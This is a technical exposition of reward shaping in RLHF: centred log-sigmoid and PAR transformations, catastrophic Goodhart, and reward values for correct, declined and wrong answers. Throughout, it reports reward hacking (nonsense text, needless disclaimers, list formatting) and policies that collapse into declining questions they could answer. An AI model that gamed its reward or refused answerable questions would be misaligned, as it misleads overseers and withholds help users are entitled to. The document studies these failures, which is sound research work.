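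Centring subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt, so the reference itself scores zero. The centred score, r − r_ref, is the log-odds that the response beats the reference. This defines a yes/no label, "better than the reference", with probability p = σ(r − r_ref). The centred score is a log-odds reward for that label, its sigmoid is a probability reward, and the log of its sigmoid is a log-probability reward.

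Suppose training raises a response's raw score from 2 to 8.

| Reference score | Chance of beating the reference | Gain in raw score | Gain in sigmoid | Gain in log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% → 99.97% | 6 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 2% → 88% | 6 | 0.86 | 3.89 |

Consider a response whose raw score rises from 2 to 8. If the reference score is 0, the response was already good, so the sigmoid and log-sigmoid add little reward. At β = 0.1, the raw gain would multiply the response's weight by e^60, while the sigmoid and log-sigmoid gains would multiply it by 3.3 and 3.5. If the reference score is 6, the same rise turns a likely loser into a likely winner, and both functions add much more reward. A sigmoid applied without centring would give the same small increase in both cases.

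### The log-sigmoid of a centred score

Wang and colleagues (2024) transformed rewards with the log-sigmoid, log σ(r − r_ref). They defined a good response as one that would beat the reference, so the transformed reward is the log-probability that a response is good. It has the same Bayesian interpretation as log p for a single label.

Once a response scores above the reference, further improvement adds little reward. For harmlessness, the references were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference for each prompt was the 85th percentile score, estimated from 64 responses sampled from the starting model.

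They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) at several strengths of KL penalty, and judged the results with two larger models not used in the reward. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw score. It also reduced two shortcuts: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Comparing at equal distance matters because smaller rewards act like a stronger KL penalty, which could otherwise account for the gain.

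On the helpfulness task, they also tried each half of the transformation alone. Centring alone changed nothing, as expected, since it only adds a constant for each prompt. The log-sigmoid alone gave worse results than the raw score because it places the reference at 0 on every prompt. On prompts where typical scores are well above 0, the curve is flat even for poor responses. Where typical scores are well below 0, the curve is almost a straight line and has no effect.

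### Good on every property

The log-sigmoid can also combine several reward models. Adding log σ(r − r_ref) for helpfulness and harmlessness gives the log of the product of the two probabilities. If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, that product is the probability that the response is good on both criteria.

Wang and colleagues compare a response with a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties with one at 45% and 99%. The raw log-odds sum to 4.39 for both responses. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so at β = 1 the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. Multiplying the probabilities assumes the properties are independent, but the order here is the same without that assumption, because the chance of being good on both must be between 80% and 90% for the first response and between 44% and 45% for the second.

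Adding plain sigmoids would instead give the expected number of properties satisfied, so a response at 99% and 2% would score slightly higher than one at 50% on both. The log-sigmoid prevents this because it has no lower limit, and a near-certain failure lowers the total by more than any success can raise it. It still allows some trade-off between properties, unlike an explicit rule that every criterion must hold.

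In the experiments, the transformed sum was better than the best weighted sum of raw scores at producing responses that exceeded the starting model's median on both properties. It also did better when the researchers skipped training and picked the highest-scoring of several samples. That setting had little reward hacking, so they attribute the gain mainly to how the scores combine.

### Preference As Reward

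Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability itself. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), works as follows:

1. Sample a response from the policy and M reference responses from the starting model.
2. Score all of them with the reward model.
3. Subtract each reference score from the policy's score, apply the sigmoid to each difference, and average the results.
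4. Give this average as the reward at the last token, with the KL penalty charged at every token.

Suppose a response scores 2 and three reference responses from the starting model score −1, 0 and 3. The response's estimated probabilities of beating them are 0.95, 0.88 and 0.27, and its reward is the average, 0.70. This is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the response beats a typical one from the starting model.

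The main experiment used the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B, about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback preference dataset, and a reward model that picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. Fu and colleagues trained with PPO for one pass through the data, using ten references per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.005. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses to single instructions, and MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations from 0 to 10. The win rates below are measured against the starting model and adjusted for response length.

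| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score standardised by its running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (min–max) | 67.0% | 4.88 |
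| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Using the raw score as the reward ruined the model. Asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, the policy strung together phrases about "cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". Clipping limits the reward at any moment, but it failed too, probably because the limits follow the running mean, so they rise with the policy's scores. When Fu and colleagues put a fixed ceiling on the score instead, a lower ceiling gave better win rates.

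Min–max rescaling came within four points of PAR without any curve. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved results with the raw score, so part of PAR's lead over the raw score may come from a smaller reward scale. Wang and colleagues matched methods by distance from the starting model, but the benchmark comparison does not. It also gives the log-sigmoid a harder reference (the 85th percentile) than PAR, so it can't show which curve is better.

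Other tests support PAR's reward shape as well as its scale. PAR kept its win rate through a second pass over the data, while the win rate with min–max rescaling fell. PAR worked about as well with one reference as with ten, and much better with one than an uncentred sigmoid did. When the sigmoid was shifted to start flat and rise late, the policy learned slowly and then hacked the reward.

#### Where PAR helps

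Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the critic, PPO's baseline network. Large, variable rewards are hard for the critic to predict, and bad predictions make updates erratic. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At their setting of γ = 0.999, this limit is a million, which is too loose to explain the benefit. A more useful limit is that a reward between 0 and 1, excluding KL penalties, has a variance of at most 0.25.

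The results on other models fit the critic explanation better than they fit the theorem. With PPO on a second dataset, training on the raw score eventually reduced Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero, while training with PAR stayed stable. PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score, and PAR's fell to about 62%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% against 81%. GRPO's standardisation can also widen the gaps that the sigmoid compressed.

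PAR had little effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit was that the policy's quality fell later, so developers had more time to stop training.

### A steeper penalty for low scores

A curve can also penalise low scores more heavily. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) apply the economic idea that a gain is worth most to someone who has little. They choose a threshold τ, multiply any shortfall below it by a penalty factor, and flatten gains above it. With their preferred settings, a harmlessness score r becomes 2r below zero and log(r + 1) above zero. Raising the score from 2 to 8 then adds 1.10 to the reward instead of 6. This is more than either sigmoid curve adds, and the reward still has no ceiling.

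They applied this to the harmlessness score of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, added the unchanged helpfulness score, and compared the result with a policy trained on the plain sum. The plain sum had led to obvious hacking. When asked about hot dog toppings, the policy added a smiley face and a statement that it was not a doctor. A larger Gemma model judged the comparisons, and the win rates exclude ties.

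| Slope below zero | Above zero | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Flattened | 75% | 52% |
| 1 | Flattened | 88% | 7% |
| 2 | Unchanged | 65% | 60% |

Removing the flattening lowered the average of the two win rates only slightly, from 63.5% to 62.5%. Removing the steeper penalty made the policy evade questions, which explains the 7%. Of its harmlessness comparisons, 82% were ties. It is unclear why a gentler penalty on harm would lead to more evasion. The threshold is also the same for every prompt, although the zero of a preference score is arbitrary. A single threshold may have worked because one network scores every prompt and its zeros happened to be roughly comparable, but Wang and colleagues' result with an uncentred curve suggests that designers cannot rely on this.

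### When rare errors are very large

The argument for limiting scores is strongest when the reward model occasionally makes an enormous mistake. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the real quality of a response and X is the error. A KL penalty may or may not keep V high when a policy maximises U, depending on how fast the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

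Suppose the starting model writes a response with an error above t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. Errors above 10,000 then have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to 0.1% and otherwise behaves as before gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.001 × log(10⁹), or 0.02. A policy that instead raises the probability of errors above a million to 0.001% also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. With rarer and larger errors, the divergence needed for the same gain can approach zero.

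If the chance of an error above t were e^−t, the same 10 points would require a divergence of about 10 in both cases. The required frequency falls as 1/t, but the logarithm in the divergence grows in proportion to t, so the two cancel. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows too slowly to offset the fall in frequency.

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the starting model. If real quality, V, is light-tailed, a small divergence cannot change its average by much, so such a policy is hardly better than the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. With a heavy-tailed reward, the constant Z in the formula for the optimum is infinite, so no best policy exists and the penalised objective can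 rise without limit. The theorem shows that bad policies can score well, but not that training will find them.

When errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, the factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so training favours high quality as if the error were absent. This result requires independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only among middling responses. Selecting for very high reward then selects middling responses, and average quality returns to its starting level.

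They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores on ordinary model-written text looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring nonsense found strings so improbable that writing such a string 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. For these models, catastrophic Goodhart does not explain over-optimisation, and errors that depend on quality are the more likely cause.

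In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made reward scores more extreme by raising the absolute value of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which preserved the ranking. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these scores using GRPO with a KL penalty, and measured quality with a stronger reward model. Measured quality rose and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept rising. Because the labels and their order had not changed, the failure came from the mapping of scores to rewards.

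Their remedy changes the penalty instead of the reward. A Rényi divergence gives much more weight to responses whose probability has grown enormously. In the example above, the order-2 version penalizes using errors above a million more than using errors above 10,000 (18.4 versus 13.8). Measured quality stayed much more stable with such penalties.

### What a bound changes

Bounding the reward limits how much a policy can gain from rare, badly misjudged responses. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, a policy that writes such a response 0.1% of the time adds at most 0.001 to its average reward, however large the raw score. The bound must apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a sigmoid to the policy's average reward does not help, because rare, enormous errors can still raise that average.

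However, a bound does not correct the ranking. Suppose a string of impressive keywords scores 8 and a useful answer scores 2, against a reference of 0. The sigmoid cuts the difference from 6 to 0.12, but the keywords still score higher. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the keywords relative to the useful answer by 3.3. With β = 0.005, as in the PAR experiments, it multiplies them by about 20 billion. When the penalty is this weak, the bound can delay the move towards the keywords but not prevent it. This fits the finding that PAR gives developers more time to stop training.

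A bound also weakens the signal among good responses. A real improvement from 4 to 6 earns 0.016 under the sigmoid instead of 2. This loss is small if the reward model cannot reliably distinguish such responses. In the PAR experiments, the reward model's predicted probability that a response beats the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. At 0.8, the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope, so it continues to reward doubtful gains well past that point. A curve that flattened earlier would reward doubtful gains less, but it would also reduce the reward for real ones.

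Bounding rewards can do harm when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits are naturally heavy-tailed. Squeezing those profits into a fixed range would train the agent to ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

A fixed curve treats equal scores alike, however uncertain they are. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) propose a reward model that gives a distribution of possible scores. They convert this distribution into the effective reward −β·log E[exp(−r/β)], where E is the average over the distribution. At β = 1, a response with a certain score of 4 keeps it, but one equally likely to deserve 0 or 8 gets only 0.69. The formula lowers uncertain high scores and leaves certain ones unchanged, so it doesn't lower the score of a keyword string that the model wrongly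 rates 8 with certainty. Correcting that error requires a better reward model. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to build one in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* by making the score depend on a small number of separate features.

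## Choosing values for correct, partial, declined and wrong answers

Judges that grade answers to factual questions often label each answer correct, wrong or declined, where "declined" covers replies such as "I don't know". The designer gives each label a value, and the gaps between the values determine how confident the policy should be before it answers.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the policy's answer has a probability q of being correct, answering earns on average

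q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Declining earns 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining when q is above λ/(1 + λ). Chow derived this kind of rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

| Penalty λ | Answer when q is above | Average reward for answering at q = 0.3 | At q = 0.6 | At q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
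| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4.5 | 82% | −2.85 | −1.2 | 0.45 |

A designer who wants a threshold t can set λ to t/(1 − t), which is 9 for a 90% threshold and 99 for a 99% threshold.

For any three values, the confidence threshold for answering is (declined − wrong)/(correct − wrong). Raising the value of declining therefore raises the threshold, as does raising the penalty for errors. With 1 for correct, 0.5 for declined and −1 for wrong, the threshold is 75%, the same as with 1, 0 and −3.

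This calculation treats q as fixed. During training, a policy can also raise q by learning to answer better, but only on questions it still tries to answer.

### Why correct/incorrect scoring pays for guessing

Many rewards and benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", which sets λ to 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average and declining scores 0, so the best policy never declines. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scoring, in both training and evaluation, rewards models for guessing when they should decline. It recommends penalising errors, giving declined answers zero or partial credit, and stating the penalty in the prompt. The model can then use the penalty to calculate its threshold for answering on each task.

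*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the problem affects training with GRPO. If a group contains only wrong and declined replies, correct/incorrect scoring gives them equal rewards, so the group has no effect. If the group also contains a correct answer, declining gets a negative advantage. The reward can therefore only make declining less common.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with a language model as the judge. One reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which sets the same confidence threshold for answering as rewards of 1 and 0. The other gave +1 for correct, 0 for declined and −1 for wrong. The results below are for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

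| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Correct/incorrect reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Correct/incorrect scoring produced 3.7 percentage points more correct answers than the three-way reward, but also 20.1 points more wrong ones. It is better only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about 18% of the value of a correct one. On hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the policy trained with the three-way reward declined 84.5% of the time, while the policy trained with correct/incorrect scoring was nearly always wrong.

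The same three-way reward reduced accuracy more without retrieval. Qwen's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its correct answers also fell, from 30.6% to 24.9%.

### Changing the value of declining

Wei and colleagues also varied the value of declining while keeping +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. The formula above gives the thresholds in this table.

| Value of declining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
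|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The policy became more cautious as the threshold rose, in line with the theory. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for declining, because it gave the largest difference between correct and wrong answers (37.2 points, against 30.8 and 34.7). But that measure also gives declined answers 0 points, so it favours the policy trained with that reward. If each declined answer counts for half a point, the policy trained with +0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2. The right reward depends on how much users value declining.

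*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave declining the same reward as a correct answer. The trained policy declined 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge that includes many obscure subjects, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The confidence threshold for answering under such a reward is 100%, so a policy that maximised the reward would decline whenever it had any doubt. Something else has to keep the policy answering, such as a KL penalty or the limited length of training.

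Labelling errors can also move the confidence threshold for answering. Suppose the grader marks only a share s of correct answers as correct, and never marks a wrong answer as correct. An answer with probability q of being correct then has probability s × q of being marked correct. With rewards of +1 for correct, 0 for declined and −1 for wrong, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if s × q is above 50%. If the grader marks 60% of correct answers as correct, q must exceed 83%. If it marks fewer than half as correct, declining always has the higher expected reward.

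This may explain what happened when Wei and colleagues kept the reward values from the successful run but replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule-based check. The policy declined about 96% of questions, and the published figures imply that it gave almost no correct answers. Strict matching can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, and a designer who saw only how often the policy declined might wrongly blame the value assigned to declining.

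### When fixed values lead to constant declining

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *KARL* that the same three values can make a policy stop answering questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, with groups of eight responses. In Llama runs with the three-way reward, accuracy dropped early in training at every batch size they tried. At the smallest batch size, 64, the policy soon declined every question. All responses in each group then received the same reward, so the policy stopped learning.

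Gao and colleagues trace the fall to the groups that the policy produces early on. Among the mixed groups that affect declining, the most common were those with only wrong and declined replies. Suppose a group has six wrong replies, which earn −1 each, and two declined ones, which earn 0. The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each declined reply has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If declining earned −0.9 instead, the advantages would be the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the gap between the two rewards. A designer therefore can't weaken the push toward declining by making it only slightly better than an error.

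The push toward declining is correct on questions that the policy cannot answer. It does harm when the same network handles many questions and declining generalizes to those that the policy could answer or could soon learn to answer.

#### Values that depend on difficulty

Gao and colleagues replaced the fixed values with ones that depend on whether the policy got the question right at least once in its eight attempts.

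| Group | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No correct answer | none occur | +1 | −1 |

This reward encourages riskier answers than +1, 0 and −1. Suppose the other seven replies in a group of eight all attempt an answer, each with probability q of being right. Declining earns +1 if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)^7, and −1 otherwise. Answering earns +1 with probability q and −1 otherwise. Before standardisation, answering is therefore better when q is greater than (1 − q)^7, which is true above about 20%. With groups of four, the threshold would be about 32%, because three other attempts are less likely to include a correct one. Gao and colleagues found that the policy was indeed more cautious with groups of four, declining 56.8% of questions compared with 40.6% for groups of eight. Groups of 16 made little further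 difference.

Training had two stages. The first applied a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else to half of the data, so that the policy kept trying to answer. The second applied the difficulty-dependent reward to all the data. The results on Natural Questions were as follows:

| Model and reward | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
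| Llama, fixed three-way | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama, difficulty-dependent | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, untrained | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, fixed three-way | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, difficulty-dependent | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

Gao and colleagues prefer their own method for both models, based on a reliability score that penalises heavy declining. In the last column, which uses the same values as the fixed reward, the fixed reward did better with Qwen. Qwen knew few of the answers, so declining most questions was a reasonable response to a 50% threshold. Frequent declining is a training failure only if the policy also declines questions it would probably get right.

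The mix of training questions also mattered. When Gao and colleagues trained on questions that Llama already answered correctly about 90% of the time, the policy declined only 0.5% of test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Their method rewards declining only in groups with no correct answer, which easy questions rarely produce. Using correct/incorrect scoring for the whole first stage also eliminated declining permanently, because the policy then wrote no declined replies in the second stage for the reward to reinforce.

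In an earlier, simpler version, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question before training and marked the question as unknown if all were wrong. On those questions, declining earned +1 and any other reply −1. This improved results with correct/incorrect scoring but slightly worsened them with the three-way reward, where the CRAG score fell from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues suggest the marks went out of date as the policy learned. Gao and colleagues avoid this by checking each new group.

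### How the reward and the KL penalty fade together

A KL penalty can fail to prevent constant declining, even if the starting model answers most questions and is therefore far from one that answers none. Che, Yuan and colleagues showed this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (August 2026). Their argument concerns the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change in the policy's parameters that would most increase the objective.

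Let P be the probability that the policy answers a question, and let v be the log-odds of answering, so that P = σ(v). Let m = (1 + λ)q − λ be the average reward for answering. The average reward on this question is P × m, and its slope with respect to v is

P(1 − P)·m.

The KL penalty compares the current choice between answering and declining with the starting model's choice, which has log-odds v0. The slope of the divergence is

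P(1 − P)·(v − v0).

The total push on v is therefore

P(1 − P)·[m − β(v − v0)].

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. As answering becomes rare, this factor weakens the effects of the reward and the penalty by the same proportion. The reward has less effect because the policy rarely produces an answer to be scored, and the penalty has less effect because it is averaged over the policy's current responses, where answers carry almost no weight.

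#### From one question to many

On a single question, the shared factor affects only how fast v changes, so v still rises if m is positive. Che and colleagues prove that a policy with a separate v for every question ends up close to the threshold rule when β is small.

A neural network uses the same parameters for many questions. Suppose λ is 4.5 and half of the questions are easy, with a 90% chance that the policy would answer correctly, while the other half are hard, with a 20% chance. Answering earns 0.45 on average for the easy questions and −3.4 for the hard ones, so answering everything earns −1.475. Through the shared parameters, the hard questions strongly reduce the policy's overall tendency to answer, while the easy ones increase it only weakly. The policy could do better by learning to tell the two kinds apart, but once answering has become rare on both, the training signal for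 distinguishing them is also weak.

The usual KL coefficients are far too small to change this. If the starting model in the example answers 88% of all questions, it earns about −1.3. A policy that always declines earns 0 and has a KL divergence of 2.1 from the starting model, so it scores higher than the starting model on the penalised objective unless the KL coefficient β is above about 0.6. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β.

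Their proof needs three main conditions:

- Answering every question must lose reward on average, which means that average accuracy is below the threshold λ/(1 + λ).
- The decisions on different questions must depend on shared parameters and on a signal with a limited range, such as a confidence score between 0 and 1.
- Declining must be an action that the policy can take during training.

Removing any one of these prevents the collapse in the models they analyse. There are also technical conditions, which they checked on their runs.

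As the policy stops answering, its average reward rises from a negative value towards 0, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement and can miss the problem, so they also need to track how often the model answers questions it can answer.

In theory, the collapse isn't permanent, because the policy's few remaining answers slowly shift towards questions it gets right, until answering again earns more reward on average than declining. If the signal has a limited range, this can take far longer than any realistic training run. In a simulation with λ = 4.5, the best policy would have answered 46.9% of questions, but the trained policy answered none when it had to pick its more likely option.

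A different penalty, KL(π0‖π), could keep the policy close to the starting model. It averages over the starting model's responses, so it grows without limit as the policy stops writing answers that the starting model often wrote, and it keeps pushing the policy back toward them with a force that does not weaken. Standard reinforcement learning for language models uses KL(π‖π0) instead.

#### Tests on language models

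Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with three random seeds and on Qwen2.5-7B with one. They used short factual questions and set the threshold at 82%. The model answered 80% of the training questions correctly only 15–35% of the time, and the rest at least 90% of the time. They required the first token to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so that they could read the probability of answering directly.

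The researchers tested the model on 500 other questions that it could answer well. In all three runs with the smaller model, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge.

A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same, including the KL penalty. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the policy to decline the easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient was zero in the collapsed runs and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 0.000000001. In the control, the reward gradient had a magnitude of 108.

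The larger model started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed within ten steps, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, when the median returned to 1.0. The mean was only 0.65, so many answerable questions remained unanswered. This single run is the only direct evidence of the late recovery in a language model.

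These tests used four hard questions for every easy one and a high penalty, to meet the theory's first condition. They also let the model decline only by choosing a single token. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free text, where a model has options between answering and refusing, such as writing "I'm not certain, but" and continuing.

### A lone answer in a group

The experiments with full language models used an algorithm that subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which adds another problem when answers are rare, because the division erases the penalty the designer chose.

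Suppose one response in a group of G is an answer with reward r, and all the others decline and earn 0. The advantage of the answer follows in three steps:

1. The mean reward is r/G, so the answer is r(G − 1)/G above it.
2. The variance is r²(G − 1)/G², so the standard deviation is |r|·√(G − 1)/G.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives √(G − 1) if r is positive and −√(G − 1) if r is negative.

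The size of r cancels. In a group of eight, a lone correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a lone wrong one has −2.65, whether λ is 1, 4.5 or 100. The average advantage of answering is

q√(G − 1) − (1 − q)√(G − 1) = (2q − 1)√(G − 1),

which is positive when q is above 50%. In effect, λ has become 1.

When q = 0.6 and λ = 4.5, answering a question loses 1.2 points on average, so the policy should decline. But if only one response in a group answers and the rest decline, that answer has an average advantage of +0.53, which makes answering more likely. The same happens for every question with q between 50% and 82%, so training encourages some of the doubtful answers that the penalty was meant to stop.

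This applies when the policy answers a question much less often than once per group. When answers are more common, a group usually contains several, and the push is again in the direction the designer's rule intends. On a question with q = 0.6, the two effects pull the answer rate towards roughly 1/G, so the group size G, which nobody chose for this purpose, determines how often the policy answers.

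Che and colleagues confirmed the cancellation by calculating all possible group outcomes for λ = 1, 2, 4.5 and 9. They also checked it with a small trained component that decided whether to answer real questions, where the push did not depend on λ once answers were rare enough. Discarding groups with equal rewards and sampling new ones does not help, since the expected push from the reward per sampled response stays the same. Leaving out the division restores the designer's threshold but does not prevent the collapse, as the language-model tests show. (The division has other effects on reward values, which a later section covers.)

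### Why some three-way rewards worked

Wei and colleagues reduced errors without making the model decline constantly, and Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report similar success in *TIAR*, which adjusts advantages to teach declining. Che and colleagues give two reasons why these results need not contradict theirs. First, both methods already set λ to 1, so replacing λ with 1 changes nothing. Second, the training questions in both studies may have been easy enough that answering everything did not lose reward, especially with retrieved documents.

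The published accuracies partly support the second reason. With retrieval, the untrained Llama model answered 48.8% of CRAG questions correctly and declined 7.7%. If it had answered every question, its accuracy would have been between 48.8% and 56.5%, which is not clearly below the 50% threshold.

The results without retrieval fit the theory less well. Qwen answered 30.6% of questions correctly and declined 21.3%, so if it had answered every question, its accuracy would have been between 31% and 52%, probably below the threshold. After training, it still answered a third of the questions and was right on 74% of those. If that policy was also trained without retrieval, the loss from answering everything was not enough to make it decline every question. GRPO training has features the theory leaves out, such as clipping, and refusals in ordinary text may behave differently from a choice between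 two symbols.

The runs on Natural Questions are closer to the theory's conditions. The untrained Llama model's accuracy there was at most 44.7%, even counting every declined question as correct. The three-way reward led the model to decline constantly at a batch size of 64, but not in the run that Gao and colleagues chose for their main comparison. Average accuracy below the threshold is therefore a warning sign, and batch size and training length probably affect how close the policy gets to always declining.

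Such low accuracy is common on difficult questions. AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark, gives +1 for correct, −1 for wrong and 0 for declined answers, and Che and colleagues note that only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero at its launch. They argue that a negative score implies training would initially push a model towards declining, if the model refuses whenever its confidence is below a sharp cut-off. That assumption is doubtful for models that also refuse because of safety training or formatting. The scores are also out of date, although the same calculation works for newer models.

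### Scoring a stated confidence

The alternative is to have the policy answer every question during training and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The Brier rule charges (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average charge is

(c − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when c equals q. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 0.6 costs 0.24 on average, reporting 0.9 costs 0.33 and reporting 1 costs 0.40. The policy earns most by reporting its confidence honestly.

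Used alone, the Brier rule lets a policy avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. An honest policy with accuracy q has an average penalty of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 at 30% accuracy and 0 at 0% accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a reward for correctness, making the total Y − (Y − c)². The average for an honest policy is then q − q(1 − q) = q², which rises with accuracy. They prove that the best policy under this kind of reward is both accurate and calibrated.

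Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier penalty. With equal weights, a calibrated policy that answers correctly with probability q has an expected reward of q². The slope of that reward is 2q, so a policy that gets almost nothing right has little incentive to improve. A weight of 2 on correctness raises the slope to 1 + 2q.

The designer applies the threshold only at deployment, showing the answer if c is above λ/(1 + λ) and "I don't know" otherwise. Different uses can therefore have different thresholds without retraining. Wei and colleagues object that a calibrated model that always answers will still give false answers to questions beyond its knowledge. This objection applies only if the system shows users its low-confidence answers.

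Putting the threshold into the training reward would bring back the original problem. In a simulation, Che and colleagues made the score constant below a confidence threshold of 0.75. The policy had no incentive to lower its confidence once it was below the threshold, so its reported confidence settled at 0.7499.

They also trained language models on the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse, with a weight of 2 on correctness. In the table, coverage is the share of answerable questions on which the reported confidence cleared the 82% threshold.

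| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Average Brier charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, start | 47% | 43% | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, end | 78–81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, end | 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

The reward avoided the collapse in every run, but the smaller model's confidence estimates remained poor. Reporting 50% for every answer would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the model's 0.22. The 7B result is much better but comes from one run. For both models, a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiments don't show whether the policy would learn equally well to state its confidence in words, which is how most users would see it.

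The guarantee of honest reporting also depends on accurate labels. The policy learns to predict the judge's verdict, so if the judge sometimes marks vague answers as correct, the policy's confidence in those answers will be too high.

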